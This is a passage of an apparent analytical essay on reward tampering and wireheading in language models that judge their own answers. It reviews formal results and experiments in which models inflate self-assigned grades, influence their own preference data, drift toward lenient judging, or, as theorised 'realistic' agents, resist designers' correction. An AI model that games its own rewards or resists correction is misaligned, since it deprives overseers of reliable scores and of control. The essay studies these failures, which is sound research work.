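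The original model does not fully fit after this substitution. In the grid, the agent could choose any moves while $\Theta_t$ stayed the same. Here the same weights determine both how likely each answer is and what score it gets, and there is no general way to change one without changing the other.

A language model also influences its reward function differently from the grid agent, which altered its own by walking somewhere. The model writes an answer, and the training algorithm then changes the reward function. Everitt and colleagues developed their theory for agents that learn while they act. They expected much of it to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but left the details for later.

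Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe *REALab*, a simulated environment for studying tampering. They note that an agent has few or no opportunities to tamper when all the learning uses data collected before it acts. The opportunities return when data collection and learning alternate, as they do in Yuan and colleagues' rounds.

The notation $\Theta_*$ implies that some setting of the parameters would score every answer as the designers intend. That is obviously true for two numbers on a grid, but a language model with billions of weights may have no such setting. For a language model, the symbol is therefore best read only as a label for the intended standard. The definition still holds, since it only requires the designers to have an aim.

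### The argument that the concept breaks down

The substitution gives a sceptic the materials for a short argument:

1. Tampering is improper influence on a reward process, so it requires a reward process distinct from the agent.
2. A model that judges its own answers with shared weights has no distinct reward process.
3. So either there is nothing to tamper with, and nothing the model does is tampering, or the weights are the reward process, and every update to the policy is tampering.

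Either way, "tampering" would no longer separate one kind of behavior from another. The argument would be valid if "distinct" meant the same thing throughout, but its meaning changes partway through.

If tampering requires a distinct reward process, the history of the idea suggests that this process need not be a separate physical object. Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, and suggest he may have been the first to encounter it. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The worry that the agent might rewrite this function to its own advantage made sense even though the function was part of the agent.

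Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a more general reason. An agent in the real world is made of the same kind of stuff as its surroundings and has no clean boundary with well-defined inputs and outputs. They consider building the reward mechanism into the agent as a sealed box, which could even punish attempts to modify it. An agent that aims for high output from the box still has a reason to take control of it, and they argue that the same problem arises for anything else designated as the true source of value.

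In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the parameters are squares on the same floor as the rocks, and only the designers' marking sets them apart. So the definition requires a designated function and conditions on how it should come to match the designers' aim, but it doesn't require the function to be in a particular place.

Under this reply, the sceptic is still right when nobody has designated an evaluator or said what its scores should measure, because the model then has nothing to tamper with. For example, a program that increases a number in its own memory is not tampering if nobody meant the number to measure anything.

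The shared weights make it harder to answer the claim that a self-judging model has no distinct reward process. But the scores from Yuan and colleagues' judge also depend on its prompt, its rubric and the procedure that averages them. With these fixed, the weights define one function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, and another that takes both and returns a score. A person who audits their own report uses the same brain for both jobs, but we can still say what the audit should cover and whether it was done properly.

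Researchers already treat the roles of agent and evaluator as separate training targets, as the Meta-Rewarding team did. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* classifies such methods by the evidence that still anchors the evaluator. Many keep a supervised starting point, human-written prompts or a human-defined judging format. Designers can name and inspect these even when the two roles share weights.

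The reply can't provide separate control. The designers can describe the judging role separately, but they can't update the answering role and be sure the judging role stays the same. Kumar and colleagues give an ordinary example of such coupling, in which a digital assistant learns from a survey its user fills in and increases the screen magnification. The change is mostly about the task, but it may push part of the survey out of sight. They expect accidental tampering to be hardest to avoid when the feedback mechanism consists of things the agent has to handle to do its job, and with shared weights the mechanism consists entirely of such things.

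### Influence without tampering

The conclusion that every update might count as tampering has some support in how researchers use the word. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) apply it to any case in which a model influences its own preference data so that training reinforces undesired behavior. They trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the good answers higher. A reward model trained on those rankings learned to reward the word itself, and further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19 percent to nearly 100.

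Given pairs of similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 percent of the time. Nobody edited any code, and the model's answers reached the reward model by the route that the designers had built for them. The result is a problem, but calling it tampering makes the term very broad. If supplying the answers that shape a reward model were enough, InstructGPT would have tampered with its reward model by writing answers for people to rank.

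Everitt and colleagues' definition is narrower because the influence has to work by breaking a condition the designers relied on. Whether Hahm and colleagues' model qualifies depends on whether its designers were relying on quality and irrelevant vocabulary not being linked. They plausibly were, although few people would have thought to state that assumption.

The same reasoning applies to updates that change a judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evaluator evolution, an ordinary property of systems designed to adapt, from judge collapse, in which a judge can no longer tell good answers from bad or learns shortcuts that a policy can exploit. Yuan and colleagues wanted their judge to change, so an update that makes it more accurate influences the reward function without breaking anything they cared about.

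The claim that every update is tampering follows only if the designers adopt the condition that the judge must never change. When the model and the judge share weights, almost any update will violate that condition, whatever answer the model wrote, so adopting it would be like forbidding the grid agent to move. The sceptic has shown that this condition is bad, but the definition of tampering still holds, and someone has to find a better condition to use with it.

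### Who sets the conditions

The designers are the obvious candidates to set the conditions, but Kumar and colleagues point out that "designer" covers two jobs. One person specifies the task and the standard for judging success, and another chooses the feedback that the agent learns from. In their framework, the agent can influence the feedback but not the standard, which nobody uses for training. A self-judging model provides much of its own feedback. If it also decided whether that feedback was still sound, it could approve its own faulty judgments, so the conditions have to come from whoever specifies the standard.

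The conditions used to define tampering should not themselves refer to tampering. Everitt and colleagues write that the conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the reward function's source code or with the feedback that trains it, which would make the definition circular. Their grid avoids this problem because its conditions specify only a square the agent must not go around and others it must not step on. Anyone could check these conditions without knowing what tampering is.

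A self-judging model needs conditions of that kind. The most natural one, that the judge's score must match the intended reward, fails because any mistake by the judge would violate it, including mistakes that existed before training. The definition would then no longer distinguish tampering from exploitation.

Tampering is better defined as a violation of conditions on the procedure. Designers can require that the judge read only the prompt, the answer and the rubric, or that training never reward the policy for the text of a grade. An engineer can check both conditions by reading the training code. Such conditions work well for the parts of the reward process outside the weights, but they don't cover changes inside the weights.

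For those, the condition has to concern the judge's behavior. For example, it could require the judge's average score and error rate to stay within a stated range on a fixed set of answers whose quality people have independently established. This isn't circular, because people can check the condition without relying on the judge's opinion or the word "tampering". It does need an outside reference point, and in this respect self-judging models differ from the systems that earlier researchers studied.

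The REALab environment stores the reward in the positions of two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the stored number until the environment next writes to it, and moving the other corrupts it permanently. Kumar and colleagues can measure the corruption exactly, as the difference between the number the environment wrote and the number the agent read. A self-judging model has no earlier, correct number to compare with, because no score exists until the model produces it.

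The rubric survey suggests tracking how consistently a judge applies its rubric during training, with scores anchored to a fixed, capable judge or to human annotations that are not used in training. It notes that nobody has yet validated this measure in experiments. Using the model's own judging from before training as the anchor would treat the original judge as correct only because it came first. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing for a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in and block important changes. In Yuan and colleagues' rounds, the later judges agreed with people slightly more often, so a rule that treated M1's verdicts as correct would have counted this improvement as a fault.

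Even with good conditions, some cases will stay unclear. Kumar and colleagues call tampering "tricky to define precisely" and admit they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs. They can measure how much corruption occurs under different policies, and that may be the more useful measurement for a model with shared weights.

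### Wireheading in the eye of the beholder

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong also concluded that the definition depends on the designers, but by a different argument. He writes about wireheading, a term that originally referred to direct stimulation of the brain and that many writers now use for tampering with one's own reward. He imagines an AI system whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button. The tester is supposed to press it when the system behaves well, but the system tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading.

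Armstrong then changes the background so that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The system runs the same software and plays the same trick, but this time it has done exactly what the designers wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading isn't a natural category and exists only relative to some goal that the reward was meant to serve.

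This seems to count against the sceptic, because plenty of useful concepts depend on someone's purposes. Whether a payment is embezzlement, for example, depends on what the owners authorized, and accountants can still find it. Armstrong's example does rule out any test for tampering that examines only the model and its behavior, and Everitt and colleagues' remark about decision processes implies the same.

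In a later essay, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing the goal the channel is meant to measure, so that the channel no longer measures that goal. His example is a system that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. Rewriting its reward counter is wireheading, and so is building a small dome around every barometer and pumping in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it isn't wireheading, because the system has changed something as large as the goal itself.

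Armstrong admits that "narrow" is a matter of degree. The domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, and no exact size marks the point where wireheading stops. He thinks the boat that circled for points probably wasn't wireheading, because its small world contained little besides targets to hit. The same behavior might count as wireheading in a rich simulation of a city.

This definition improves on Everitt and colleagues' by not requiring anyone to designate the channel in advance. One can check whether some part of a finished system serves as a narrow measurement of a much larger goal. A grade of a few tokens at the end of an answer clearly does. A judge that shares all its weights with the policy is harder to classify, because the channel is as big as the model even though the score is a single number.

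A commenter on the essay asked why we should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, since the cure is always a reward that matches the real goal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) give a practical reason. Designers need to replace a badly chosen reward function with a better one, but if the agent can control its own measurements, a better function won't help until they take that control away.

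### Three test cases

A self-assigned score can rise without the work improving in three ways, and the definition of tampering applies differently to each. The model may write itself a high grade, it may produce a wrong answer that its judge accepts, or training may make its judge more lenient.

Africa and Ting describe the simplest case of a self-written grade, in which the model's action is an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $g$. Inflating the grade doesn't change the reward function, which is "take the number the model wrote", so it isn't reward function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. It is input tampering, provided the designers meant the grade to report the quality of the answer. A model that writes 1 for every answer has cut the link between quality and the number that reaches the reward function, but one that is a little too generous, as a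 human grader might be, could still be within the range the designers allowed.

If the designers never meant $g$ to report anything, writing 1 every time is merely the best move in an odd game, like tricking the inspector. Training also affects the grade more directly here than in the update rule above. The grade is part of the text the model generates, so a high reward makes the tokens of the high grade more probable. This case is the clearest one under the definition, and Armstrong's definition classifies it the same way.

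When a judge accepts a wrong answer, this normally counts as exploitation rather than tampering. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, so it will approve some wrong answers. When the policy finds one of these, the judge still reads the intended input and applies its existing standard. The policy has influenced the score only in the way any answer does. This is true even if the policy and the judge share weights, since the judge would make the same mistake about the same answer from any source.

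A wrong answer might contain an instruction to award full marks, or report the results of a test that the model never ran. If the conditions say that the judge should receive a solution and truthful evidence about it, this is input tampering, like the fake diamond on the lens. A confident tone or a tidy layout falls somewhere between input tampering and a wrong answer that merely looks plausible. A self-judging model receives the solution and any attempt to persuade the judge as one piece of text, so designers who care about that boundary will have to draw it themselves.

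The lenient judge is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose an answer scores 3 before an update and 4 after it, though neither the answer nor the rubric has changed. The evaluator has drifted, so $R(x,y;\theta_{t+1})$ is higher than $R(x,y;\theta_t)$ for the same $x$ and $y$. Unlike in the other two cases, the reward function itself has changed, and training on the policy's own answers caused the change. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) uses a setup where this can happen at every step, because the policy judges its own arguments and updates the shared weights each time.

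If the designers required the judge's standard to stay within a stated range, and training on the policy's answers pushed it outside that range, the change meets the literal definition of tampering, which does not require intent. To count as reward hacking, the change must also raise scores without a matching rise in quality. This excludes a judge that became stricter or stopped marking good answers down.

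Even so, "tampering" fits awkwardly. The grid agent had a harmless alternative to stepping on the parameter squares, but a policy that shares weights with its judge may have no answer that would leave the judge unchanged. The simple update rule also doesn't reward the policy for making later judgments more lenient, and the designers chose the setup in which learning to answer changes the judging. "Evaluator drift" describes the change without attributing it to the policy. "Tampering" is the better word when training favors answers specifically because of their effect on the judge. Showing that requires knowing how the rewards reached the weights as well as how the scores changed.

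## Using one's own evaluation versus maximizing its output

Training can favor an answer for its effect on the judge only if something in the system gains from a more lenient judge. Whether an idealized agent gains depends on how it uses its evaluator. It gains if it tries to make the evaluator give a high score, but not if it uses its current evaluator to decide which future is best, even if the evaluator is part of the agent.

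### Two ways to wire in an evaluator

Daniel Dewey drew this distinction in *Learning What to Value* (2011). An idealized reinforcement learner predicts the rewards that each plan would bring and picks the plan with the largest expected total. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, has a utility function $U$, which gives a value to a whole history $h$ of actions and observations. The two agents maximize different things:

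$$\text{reinforcement learner: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{observation-utility maximizer: } \mathbb{E}\left[U(h)\right]$$

The reward $r_t$ is whatever number the agent receives at time $t$, so a reward maximizer prefers plans that make those numbers larger. A utility maximizer instead applies its utility function $U$ to the histories it predicts. In some of those histories it replaces $U$ with a function that gives higher values, but it still evaluates them with the $U$ it has while planning.

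Abram Demski's 2017 essay *Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function* considers a box that calculates utility correctly. A reinforcement learner that receives its reward from the box has a reason to tamper with it, as with the sealed box in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. Designers could instead put the same box inside the planning process, where the agent uses it to rate possible futures. This agent can also consider tampering with the box, but it rates the resulting future with the box in its present state, which gives that future no higher rating because of the tampering.

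Demski likens the difference between using one's own evaluation and maximizing its output to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the box", whatever that function becomes, while an agent that uses its own evaluation maximizes the function that is in the box now.

He calls the problem this rewiring solves the "easy problem" of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody can build the box. For example, if an assistant's goal is to satisfy a person, the standard is in the person's head, and the assistant might find it easier to change the person than to serve them.

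Dewey had a proposal for agents that don't know their utility function. A value learner considers many candidate functions and weights each by its probability given the history so far:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)\Big]$$

This agent can learn what people want without treating a reward signal as the goal. But $h$ appears twice in the formula, because the agent's history is both the outcome being evaluated and the evidence about which utility function is right. If a person's approval counts as evidence in $P(U \mid h)$ regardless of how the agent obtained it, the agent can score higher by manipulating the person. Demski doubts that adding uncertainty solves the hard problem, since it is unclear how to set up that uncertainty correctly.

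Everitt and colleagues analyze a similar design, which they call direct learning. The agent pursues the intended reward and treats what users tell it as evidence about that reward. Under suitable assumptions, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. The design is vulnerable to errors in the designer's model of how the evidence relates to the intended reward. The agent can't check this model against experience because it never observes the intended reward. A model that assumes users act rationally also doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted.

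Demski also describes a case in which the easy problem turns back into the hard one. An agent's utility function may be fixed but too difficult to compute, so the agent has to reason about its output. He imagines an AI system that wants to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after careful deliberation. The system can't run such a society, so it estimates the decision. But the imagined society might simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the system that makes the same choices. If the copy could take over the society's deliberation, the system could make its own goal something easy by choosing to take over.

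The agent's choice helps determine what its utility function is, even though nobody has rewritten the function here. Demski suggests that the agent should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function, and count only their effects on the real world. A language model that judges itself faces a more modest version of this problem. It may have to guess what grade it will give an answer while still writing it, and a general tendency to be generous would affect both the guess and the grade.

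### Judging the future by today's standard

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed the same remedy for his Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program, by having it evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. At time $k$, an ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the first of these sums and a current-reward-function agent maximizes the second:

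$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in the index on $\Theta$. The first scores what happens at each later time with the reward function in force at that time, while the second scores everything with the present reward function.

Suppose a model will write ten more answers. If it works normally, its current judge will give each a 6. It could instead make the judge more lenient, so that every answer gets a 10, and let quality slip to a level that the current judge would score at 4. This would raise the total score the answers receive from 60 to 100, but lower the total the current judge would give them from 60 to 40.

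Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved what follows for three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves at any time:

| Agent | Standard it applies to the future | Whose future actions it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its current policy's (the result holds either way) | Gives itself a standard that is always satisfied |
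| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its current policy's | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Those of the policy it will actually have | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each future step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A hedonistic agent that switches to a utility function that always returns 1 then gets $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever else it does, which is the most any agent could get. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 10.

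In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to a constant 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because its current utility function rewards winning at chess, and its future self would no longer have a reason to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent hacking the chess program to report a win, because it covers changes to the utility function and not to the information that function evaluates.

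The realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. And if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own earlier work, for example by removing rocks that it had carefully delivered. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues treat the agent's response to this time inconsistency (TI) as a choice for designers. A "TI-considering" agent plans around it, as the realistic agent does, and so tries to keep its present reward function. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will choose all its future actions by its present reward function, although it will actually follow whatever reward function it has by then.

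On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the reward parameters start out reversed, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent takes neither of the forbidden actions and ends up gathering diamonds. By the 2021 definition, the TI-considering agent tampers even though it isn't trying to inflate its score. The user can correct the TI-ignoring agent because of the same indifference that looked like a hazard in the 2016 paper. Which agent is preferable depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it.

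### Three assumptions and a judge with shared weights

These results rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the state of the world.
- It is uninformative, meaning that knowing it wouldn't help anyone predict what happens next.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores what happens and doesn't care which reward function the agent will have later.

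If all three conditions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if privacy and the state-based condition alone hold.

Privacy can fail even when the reward function is separate. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Privacy fails much more directly with shared weights, because the weights $\theta_{t+1}$ that produce the next score also produce the next answer. A change to the evaluator therefore changes what happens in the world even if no one reads a score.

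The assumption still fails even if the weights affect the world only through the agent's next action. The theory allows that effect, but in the theory the reward function influences the action because the agent chooses the action to satisfy it. A language model uses the same parameters to answer and to judge, but it doesn't normally choose its next answer by consulting its own judgment.

When the same training update changes both a model's abilities and its judge, even a well-designed planner can have a reason to change the judge. Suppose a model plans over several rounds of training and rates everything by its present standard. It would favor an update that made its successor better at algebra, since it rates good algebra highly. If the update also made the judge a little too kind to bad essays, the model might still accept it because the improvement in algebra outweighed the harm. The theorem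 that such an agent has an incentive only to preserve its evaluator therefore no longer applies. The model still gains nothing from higher future scores as such, because the sum it maximizes doesn't include them.

Shared weights also break the second assumption, because knowing the weights would help predict what happens next. They hold much of what the model knows about the world, and they determine its later answers. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't rely on the second assumption, but it does rely on privacy.

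The state-based condition holds in the simplest setup, where the judge reads a prompt, an answer and a rubric and does not evaluate its own future weights. It is less certain to hold when a model also judges its own judgments, as in Meta-Rewarding, because the evaluator's behavior is then scored too. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and they recommend checking case by case how badly the assumptions fail and with what consequences.

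### What a training step gives credit for

All of these agents plan, but a language model can go through self-rewarding training without planning anything, because a separate algorithm changes its weights. Everitt and colleagues also separate learning from self-modification in their 2016 theory. They point out that standard learning algorithms don't modify their policy in the paper's sense, because the rule that turns past experience into actions stays the same.

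In Yuan and colleagues' rounds, M1's labels determine which data are used to train M2, so M2's leniency can't affect which answers M1 preferred. A round therefore resembles current-reward-function optimization with a horizon of one answer. The two sums are equal at that horizon because each contains only one score, which the judge gives before the update.

The same holds when the self-judge supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, as long as the algorithm treats each score as a constant. Suppose instead that training aimed to raise the expected self-assigned score by any available route:

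$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

The weights appear twice, once in the policy and once in the judge, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{write answers that score well}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R(x,y;\theta)\right]}_{\text{score answers more highly}}$$

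An ordinary policy-gradient step uses the first part and omits the second. It gives no credit for softening the judge.

The judge can become more lenient even when the update treats its scores as fixed. Suppose a model uses one weight $\theta$ both to answer and to judge. The weight starts at 0, where the model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a confident one. The judge gives the plain answer 5 and the confident answer $6 + \theta$. Raising $\theta$ also makes the confident answer more likely, since its probability is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start, the gradient of the expected score is 0.25 from the change in probability plus 0.5 from the change in the judge's score. The ordinary update uses only the first part. With a step size of 0.4, it moves $\theta$ to 0.1 on average, which raises the confident answer's score to 6.1. An update that used both parts would move $\theta$ to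 0.3 and the score to 6.3.

In the full update, part of the change happened because it raised the score, which is an incentive to change the evaluator. In the ordinary update, the judge changes as a by-product of making one answer more likely. This change can still do damage, and it can reinforce itself. The confident answer now leads by 1.1 points instead of 1, so the next step will favor it slightly more.

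Developers can also reintroduce the missing incentive without noticing. They might let the gradient pass through the judge's score, which restores the second part, or use self-assigned scores to choose between training runs. For example, a team might train ten versions with different settings and keep the one that gives itself the highest average score. Choosing between runs this way would reward leniency even though no step within any run did.

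### When a model could have the incentive itself

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. A self-judging policy may well be able to make its judge more lenient by writing answers that shift their shared weights that way. Whether this would increase its reward depends on which rewards count. It wouldn't if only the score for the current answer counts, because that score is given before the judge changes.

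A model that understood its training could consider how its answers would affect a later judge. It would have to know that its answers help train that judge, predict at least roughly which ones would make it more lenient, and care about something that comes after the update. If it cared about future scores, like the hedonistic agent, it might try to make the judge more lenient. If it cared about keeping its present standards, like the realistic agent, it might try to write answers that leave the judge unchanged. Both would count as attempts to influence the evaluator, but only the first would aim to inflate the score.

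If an answer gives up a point now to make the judge more lenient later, ordinary training responds only to the lost point and makes such answers less likely. The strategy would last longest where it lost no points, in answers that already scored well and also happened to make the judge more lenient. But leniency that arose as a by-product, without any strategy, would look much the same, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely in any case.

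Varying what a model believes about its training could help to distinguish an incentive to soften its judge from softening that is only a by-product. Researchers could tell the model in some trials that its answers will train its judge, and in others that a separate judge will stay fixed, while keeping the current scoring the same. A by-product doesn't depend on what the model has been told about later updates, so if the model switched to answers that softened the judge only when it believed they would have that effect, that would be good evidence of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues warn against assuming that this behavior takes sophisticated reasoning, since a system can become competent at something without understanding it.

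### Whether a trained policy wants its reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 to a premise behind much of this discussion, that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In his account, the training algorithm uses reward to change a policy, and the policy needn't have reward as a goal. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot was doing at the time, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to seize the button, because pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the bin.

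Turner adds that a selection process doesn't have to produce agents that pursue what it selects for. Evolution, for example, selected animals for reproductive fitness without making fitness their goal. He also discounts the theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge on whatever policy earns the most reward, because they assume the agent will try every action often enough. A sensible agent avoids some actions, such as trying cocaine, even if they would be rewarding.

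A reasonable reply is that once a policy understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will often beat simply trying to do the task, and training could then select for that way of choosing. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked the fact that language models read about reward long before reinforcement learning begins. An update may therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a policy already has. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He cites as support the 2024 experiment, in which Anthropic's model rarely rewrote its reward code.

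Turner's concession matters more for a model that judges itself, because such a model has read scoring rubrics and written scores many times during training and is already familiar with the idea of a high score. This familiarity makes a motive to judge more leniently easier to acquire, but it doesn't show that any model has acquired one. Leniency can also arise as a by-product of training without such a motive, and Turner's objection doesn't apply to that case.

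Turner also argues against giving an agent the goal of making plans that an evaluator rates highly. He compares an imaginary child who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work with one who wants to work hard. The first child has a reason to find plans that would fool his mother. The second may make mistakes about what hard work involves, but he isn't looking for plans that exploit those mistakes.

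Turner quotes Demski's box and says that better wiring doesn't solve this problem. The first child already uses his evaluator directly to rate possible futures, so he would gain nothing by altering it, but he looks for futures that it overrates.

Demski's essay answers part of this. If the box correctly calculates what matters, maximizing its function is the same as pursuing what matters. The first child's box contains a prediction of somebody else's opinion, so he faces the hard problem. Demski describes agents that seek human approval as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using a person as the box. Turner thinks this attempt fails when the agent can choose among a rich set of actions, because some of them will exploit the person's errors. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand a policy as intelligent as the evaluator.

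A commenter on Turner's argument replied that instilling a value directly carries a similar risk. The mother might accidentally raise a child who loves difficulty for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. A defender of Turner's view answered that instilling a value directly only requires the child to learn the intended value, while the evaluation approach requires both that the child care about the evaluation and that the evaluation be impossible to fool. The commenter thought both difficulties arise because people can't reliably tell good plans from bad ones. Neither person thought the choice between the approaches was obvious.

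Turner's argument concerns what an agent wants, and he says it doesn't cover the use of grades in training. A policy trained on its own grades could come to care about writing good answers, but the procedure around it may still search for high grades. For example, Zhang and colleagues' model keeps the candidate it rates best at each step. This tends to select candidates that the judge overrates, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and its judge never changes.

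## When the model writes its own grade

When a model writes its own grade, each action is an answer plus a grade, and training uses the grade as the reward. The model can write a high grade whatever its answer is, so it doesn't have to find answers that a judge overrates. Africa and Ting worked out what an ideal agent would do in this setup and then put two small language models in it.

### Why a high grade beats honest work

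The formal model starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the reward depends on an observation of the world rather than on the world itself. The agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a state $s'$. The reward process then receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ and turns it into an observed reward between 0 and 1. The intended reward depends on the true state, such as how good a summary is.

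Some actions affect the observation only through the state:

$$O(o \mid s',a) = O(o \mid s')$$

Africa and Ting call these actions task-focused. An agent that sticks to them can raise its score only by changing the state, for instance by writing a better summary. Now suppose that the agent also has an action $a_w$ that brings a reward of 1 in every state, while no task-focused action has an expected reward above some $r_{\text{task}}$ smaller than 1. Let each future reward count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it. The dominance lemma states that $a_w$ beats every task-focused action, in every state, by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The proof takes three lines:

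$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a_w) &= 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \\
Q(s,a) &\le r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \\
Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a) &\ge 1 - r_{\text{task}}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterward. Repeating $a_w$ forever gives the largest possible total. The bound for honest work assumes a perfect reward at every later step, so honest work falls short by at least the reward it loses now. If the best honest reward is 0.7, the shortfall is at least 0.3.

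For a self-grading model, $a_w$ is any answer followed by a grade of 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not bad answers, because an excellent summary with a grade of 1 earns the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1. The lemma also describes the optimal policy, which a real training run may never reach.

### What two small models did

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

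In the two conditions with self-grades, the model wrote an answer and then graded it. The training algorithm made both the answer and the grade more probable when the reward was above a running average, and less probable when it was below. If the self-grade is the reward and the average is 0.7, a bad summary graded 1 is reinforced more strongly than a good one graded 0.8, because its grade is 0.3 above the average rather than 0.1.

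| Condition | What the model earned | Result in summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reward | Measured quality | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Self-grade without effect | Measured quality | Average grade about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Self-grade as reward | Its own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05; average grade about 0.92 above accuracy |

Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. It was 0.92 when the model was rewarded for its grade and 0.55 when it was not. Both self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so Africa and Ting can attribute the difference, about 0.37, to rewarding the grade. Anyone who saw only the 0.92 would badly overestimate the effect of the reward, because more than half of that inflation appeared without it.

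Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Some of it may come from a mismatch of scales, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.8 may be judging it fairly by a standard that ROUGE doesn't measure. The mismatch affects both conditions, so it distorts the comparison between them less.

On sentiment and arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, grades that had no effect on the reward showed almost no inflation, or were slightly too low. When the grade became the reward, inflation on sentiment reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation becomes attractive sooner on ambiguous tasks, because honest work on them can be expected to earn less reward. Inflation on sentiment is also smaller simply because a grade can't exceed 1. Inflation therefore can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy,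 so a model that is usually right has little room to inflate.

Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. But only the grade determined the reward in that condition, so a right answer increased the reward only if the model tended to grade right answers higher. It's also possible that Mistral could already do much of this arithmetic and nothing in training pushed it to stop.

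The experiment covers two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a very simple way to cheat. A larger model might resist inflating its grades, or might inflate them less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn against relying on the condition where the grade had no effect on the reward. A model that understood its situation could still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or select its outputs as training data.

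### A report or a choice

"Tampering" can be a fair word even though this experiment lets the model set its own reward, because being able to write any number doesn't mean having permission to. Suppose a company reimburses whatever its employees put on an expenses form. An employee who spends $20 on lunch and writes $50 has falsified a report, even though the company handed over the form and never checks it. If the company instead offers a lunch allowance of any amount up to $50, an employee who always asks for $50 has done nothing wrong, even though the forms and payments could be identical to those at the first company.

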